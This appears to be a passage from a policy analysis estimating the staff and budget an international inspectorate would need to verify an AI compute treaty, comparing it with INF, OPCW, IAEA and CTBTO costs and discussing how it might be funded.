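Take 300 sites as an illustration. That is the roughly 100 large data centres already known plus 200 more, which is how many it would take to hold the rest of the world's AI computing power if they averaged 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Many are probably smaller, so 300 sites would cover less than the whole. If each visit followed the INF pattern of ten people for seven days, including travel, the sum is:

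300 × 2 × 10 × 7 × 2 = 84,000 person-days

84,000 ÷ 220 = about 380 inspectors

380 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = about 570 staff

570 × $429,000 = about $245 million a year

The one-third support share and the $429,000 per staff member both come from the CTBTO's accounts for 2025.

### Checking the result against real inspectorates

The illustration's 600 visits a year would cost about $89 million a year, after adjusting OSIA's $60,000 a visit for inflation. The table compares this with other ways of pricing the same visits.

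| Basis | Cost of 600 visits | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OSIA, $60,000 a visit in 1990 | $89 million | Travel and some pay, but not full-time military staff |
| OPCW verification budget, per industry inspection | $111 million | Inspectors and verification staff, but not administration |
| OSIA, $95,000 a visit in 1990 | $140 million | Travel and the whole team's pay |
| The formula, at the CTBTO's cost per head | $245 million | Pay, support staff, equipment and contracts |
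| IAEA safeguards, per day in the field | $640 million | The whole department, including laboratories and analysts |

The chemical weapons figure comes from the 2026 budget, in which OPCW (2025) set aside €33.2 million for verification and approved 210 industry inspections. That is about $185,000 per inspection, which is still a little too high because the money also pays for checks on chemical weapons and the plants that made them.

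Most of the gap between $89 million and $245 million is organisational overhead. OSIA's cost per visit left out headquarters, training, computers and most salaries. The CTBTO's cost per head includes all of these, along with the contracts that keep more than 300 monitoring stations running, which a data-centre inspectorate would not need.

The IAEA figure is high for different reasons. Its inspectors average 52 days a year in the field, including travel and rest according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). The formula assumes 110 days, which looks optimistic. The IAEA also spends heavily on work away from the sites. Its 2026 budget gives the three divisions that carry out inspections €68.6 million, only 40 per cent of the money for verification. Most of the rest pays for instruments, information analysis, laboratories and computing.

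Those three divisions cost about $5,600 per day in the field, using the 2023 count of days, compared with $5,800 in the illustration. So the formula probably underestimates the number of inspectors and overestimates the cost of each, and the two errors roughly cancel. On that evidence, $245 million is a fair estimate for the visits alone, excluding sensors and analysts.

### Three additions

Inspectors cannot observe what happens between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. To address this gap, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes combining audits of major data centres with data from the chips, cloud companies' usage records and a right to request challenge inspections.

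**Chip plants.** Monitoring a plant's gate as at Votkinsk, with 30 people on site, would cost about $25 million a year today. A chip plant might need only ten people on site, because inspectors would have no perimeter to patrol and machines could read most serial numbers. That would cost about a third as much, or $8.3 million a year per plant. The central case assumes ten plants, which would cost $83 million a year and need about 250 staff, including the 100 on site.

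**Sensors and analysis.** The CTBTO's first seismic stations cost about $670,000 each in today's prices. If equipping a data centre cost the same and the equipment lasted five years, a budget of $250,000 per site per year would cover replacement and leave almost $120,000 for maintenance. That comes to $75 million a year for 300 sites. An analysis centre the size of the CTBTO's, with 103 people plus their share of support staff, would add $29 million a year, assuming the CTBTO's annual cost of $190,000 per person, excluding outside contracts.

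A standby team for AI inspections would probably cost less than the roughly $11 million a year that the CTBTO spends on staying ready for a challenge inspection, because it would not need 150 tonnes of equipment. Ten inspections at OSIA's cost per visit, including pay, would add only about $2.3 million.

### Low, central and high cases

The low case covers only the 100 or so largest known sites, in line with *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which argues that inspectors should visit only the largest clusters. The high case covers 2,100 sites, assuming that the data centres not yet tracked average 10,000 H100-equivalents. It also assumes Votkinsk-sized teams at the chip plants, twice as many analysts and a second standby team. Amounts are in millions of 2025 dollars a year.

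| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 100 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Chip plants | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Site visits | 82 | 245 | 1,720 |
| Residents at chip plants | 42 | 83 | 500 |
| Sensors and analysis | 54 | 104 | 584 |
| Standby team | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| **Total budget** | **189** | **443** | **2,826** |
| **Total staff** | **About 520** | **About 1,020** | **About 5,900** |

In the central case, the inspectorate would have about twice the budget of the IAEA's safeguards department and about a fifth more staff. In the high case, it would be far bigger than any arms control inspectorate so far. Early forecasts for INF, START and CFE were too high mainly because they were based on more inspections than negotiators finally accepted, and these estimates could be too high for the same reason.

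Beyond 2,100 sites the method stops making sense. Visiting 20,000 sites twice a year would take 38,000 staff and more than $16 billion.

### What moves the total most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the effect on the $245 million for site visits.

| Assumption | Central value | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 300 | 100: $82 million | 2,100: $1,720 million |
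| Visits a year | 2 | 1: $123 million | 4: $490 million |
| Size of a visit | 10 people, 7 days | 6 people, 4 days: $84 million | 10 people, 14 days: $490 million |
| Days in the field per inspector | 110 | 52, as at the IAEA: $520 million | – |
| Support and analysis share | One-third | One-fifth: $205 million | Two-thirds, as at the IAEA: $490 million |
| Cost per staff member | $429,000 | $190,000: $109 million | $458,000: $262 million |

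The formula multiplies its assumptions, so doubling any of the first three doubles the cost. The number of sites matters most only because it is the least certain. It depends on the threshold negotiators choose, whereas the cost of employing an international official is fairly well known.

On a four-day trip, six inspectors could make the 300 random checks that suit an ordinary site. Finding 1,000 missing chips among a million would take 3,000 checks, which would keep ten inspectors busy for more than six working days. A ten-person team, the size used under the INF Treaty, therefore suits the few giant sites but is wasteful nearly everywhere else.

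Inspectors could also visit small sites less often. Suppose that each year they sent full teams to the 100 largest sites twice, and six people for four days to each of a random tenth of the other 2,000. This would take 37,600 person-days and require about 260 staff and $110 million, compared with $1.72 billion for visiting all 2,100 sites twice. But a single small site breaking the rules would have only a 10 per cent chance of a visit in any year.

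Permanent inspectors would raise the cost. Scher and colleagues want continuous verification at declared clusters, with on-site inspectors as one method, and point out that American slaughterhouses already cannot operate without government inspectors present. Ten resident inspectors at each of 300 data centres would cost about $2.5 billion a year at the rate used for chip plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a cheaper version, in which both sides use a data centre's existing fences and cameras to monitor its gates, and rates this as highly feasible within two years.

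### The first year

According to Krass, most of a treaty's cost generally falls between signature and a few years after it takes effect. An AI treaty would also have high early costs. If it allowed 120 days for baseline inspections, as START did, each inspector could make about eight visits, so covering 300 sites would take 375 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 380 in the central case. If it allowed only 60 days, as INF did, it would need 750 inspectors, half of whom would have little to do afterwards.

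Those 380 would have to be trained, and therefore paid, before the treaty took effect. Employing all 570 inspection and support staff for six months at $190,000 a year would cost $54 million. Fitting out 300 data centres with sensors at $670,000 each would cost another $200 million. Start-up would therefore cost about $250 million, more than half a normal year's budget. Recruitment alone could delay the start. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree its standard inspection terms.

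Costs may not fall much after that either, because the number of data centres is still growing, whereas INF sites closed as the missiles were eliminated. The IAEA reports that the number of nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards has risen by 17 per cent since 2010, and it expects the growth to continue.

### What the hosts would spend

These budgets exclude the hosts' costs, which were usually higher than the inspectors' under the arms treaties. With one escort for every inspector, the 600 visits would take 42,000 escort days a year, or full-time work for about 190 people. American treaty staff cost $158,000 each a year in today's money, so the escorts would cost about $30 million a year.

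Lost computing time is harder to estimate. An H100 that costs $31,000 and lasts four years costs about 90 cents an hour to own. At a site with 100,000 chips in 1,400 racks, 300 chips picked at random would be spread across about 270 racks. If reading a serial number meant switching off a rack for an hour, the site would lose about $17,000 of chip time per visit, or $10 million a year across all 600 visits. If the inspection stopped the whole site for eight hours, the loss would be about $700,000 per visit and $430 million a year, nearly as much as the inspectorate's budget.

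The inspection procedure therefore matters as much to the hosts as the number of visits. Operators could reduce the loss by printing serial numbers where inspectors can read them without touching the machine, or by letting inspectors check racks that are already shut down for repair. They would still have to cover equipment they wanted to keep secret, as American bases did.

### Are missile inspections a fair comparison?

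Chips are smaller, more numerous and replaced more often than missiles, and they are privately owned. Their number affects the budget less than their rapid replacement does, because inspectors can check a random sample of a few hundred out of 100,000. The computing power of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, so a site could almost double its computing power between two visits six months apart. Inspectors would handle this better by watching deliveries than by counting more often.

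Krass repeats an older observation that inspections are most useful when they are least needed, as they were under the INF Treaty, when neither side had much reason to cheat. AI chips are gaining value, and a government that expected a decisive advantage from a secret cluster would have far more reason to obstruct inspectors. OSIA's costs come from inspecting willing hosts, so they may be too low an estimate for inspecting AI compute.

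An AI inspectorate would need spare inspectors for each country, and could not safely cut its field staff as it installed sensors, because a host government can obstruct both. Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022. It let the agency install some new cameras in 2023 but denied it access to the recordings, and it withdrew permission for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

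If a tenth of the 380 inspectors were specialists who had to be paid $1 million each instead of $130,000, the extra cost would be about $33 million, or 7 per cent of the central budget. Keeping these specialists could be harder than paying them. The OPCW limits staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. Under the same limit, an AI inspectorate would have to replace more than 50 inspectors a year. It could borrow experts from member states, as the CTBTO does, but AI experts might come from companies that compete with the ones they inspect.

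The comparison does not hold if the treaty limits what chips do rather than how many there are. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, but the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes tapping a data centre's network and rerunning some of its work on trusted computers to check that the work matches what the operator declared. The system could be fitted to existing data centres quickly, but the trusted computers would be expensive. Rerunning one-thousandth of the world's AI work would take about 37,000 H100-equivalents. At the price of an H100, they would cost $1.15 billion, or $290 million a year over four years, excluding electricity. This would raise the central budget by two-thirds.

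An international body might also lack satellite intelligence. Among the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, only bilateral ones had clauses protecting national technical means, such as satellites, from interference. An AI treaty with many members would therefore have little precedent for such protection.

However, large data centres are few, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that they and their power sources are visible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses less confidence about finding deliberately hidden ones, such as data centres under water, and suggests looking at sales of the specialised equipment they need. It also proposes checking a building's design against its plans, as the IAEA does, to rule out hidden rooms. These methods would mostly need analysts, so they would be cheap compared with visits.

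Remote checks could also replace some visits, but they would save little money. If sensors allowed inspectors to visit each site once a year instead of twice, the inspectorate would save $123 million a year. The sensors and analysts would cost $104 million a year, leaving a net saving of $19 million. Sensors are more useful for monitoring sites during the months when no inspectors are there.

### Compared with spending on AI data centres

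Nvidia sold AI chips at a rate of about 4.4 million a year in 2025. At the H100's price of roughly $31,000, a year's sales would cost about $140 billion. Total spending on AI data centres in 2026 is much higher, because that figure leaves out buildings, power equipment, other companies' chips and a year of growth.

The central budget is 0.3 per cent of even that low figure, the low case is a little over 0.1 per cent, and the high case is 2 per cent. The central budget would buy about 14,000 H100s, enough for one small data centre. Cost is therefore unlikely to make an inspectorate impossible, at least if the treaty covers only large sites. Companies would probably worry more about losing computing time and exposing trade secrets.

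Governments may see the cost differently, because they would pay for the inspectorate while companies did most of the spending on AI. The arms treaties also saved money by shrinking armed forces, which an AI treaty would not do. The Congressional Budget Office expected START and CFE to reduce American defence spending by at least $9 billion a year, while all five agreements it studied would cost at most $0.7 billion a year to carry out after the first few years.

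### Who might pay

International inspectorates are usually funded by assessed contributions from their members, which provide €80.0 million of the OPCW's €82.9 million budget for 2026. If the United States paid 22 per cent of the AI inspectorate's budget, its share at the CTBTO, it would owe about $97 million a year in the central case. Members may pay late or not at all. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the IAEA's contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total, were still outstanding. The OPCW aims to keep a reserve of €8 million to €9 million, about a tenth of its budget. A reserve of the same proportion at the AI inspectorate would cover less than half of a missing American payment.

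Billing countries by their share of the world's AI computing power would charge the most to those with the most to inspect. One estimate puts the US share at 77.6 per cent and China's at 10.8 per cent, so they would pay about $344 million and $48 million respectively. The OPCW offers a small precedent, since states repay some of the cost of verifying their own chemical weapons and former weapons plants. But it would be hard for an inspectorate to appear independent of a government that provided three-quarters of its money.

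A levy on new chips would avoid annual bills to governments. Spread over ten million chips a year, the central budget comes to about $44 per chip, which is trivial next to the price of an H100. Inspectors at the plants would already be counting the chips, and only a few companies would have to pay. But if the treaty slowed chip production, the inspectorate's income would fall while the existing chips still needed checking. Assessed contributions could cover the fixed costs, and the levy could pay for the sensors and the resident inspectors at chip plants.

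Voluntary donations suit one-time purchases such as the first set of sensors, but they are a poor way to pay inspectors. Inspections are also easy to cut when money is short. The OPCW's members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026, down from the usual 241, under a budget that barely grew. India objected that the same money could have paid for all 241.
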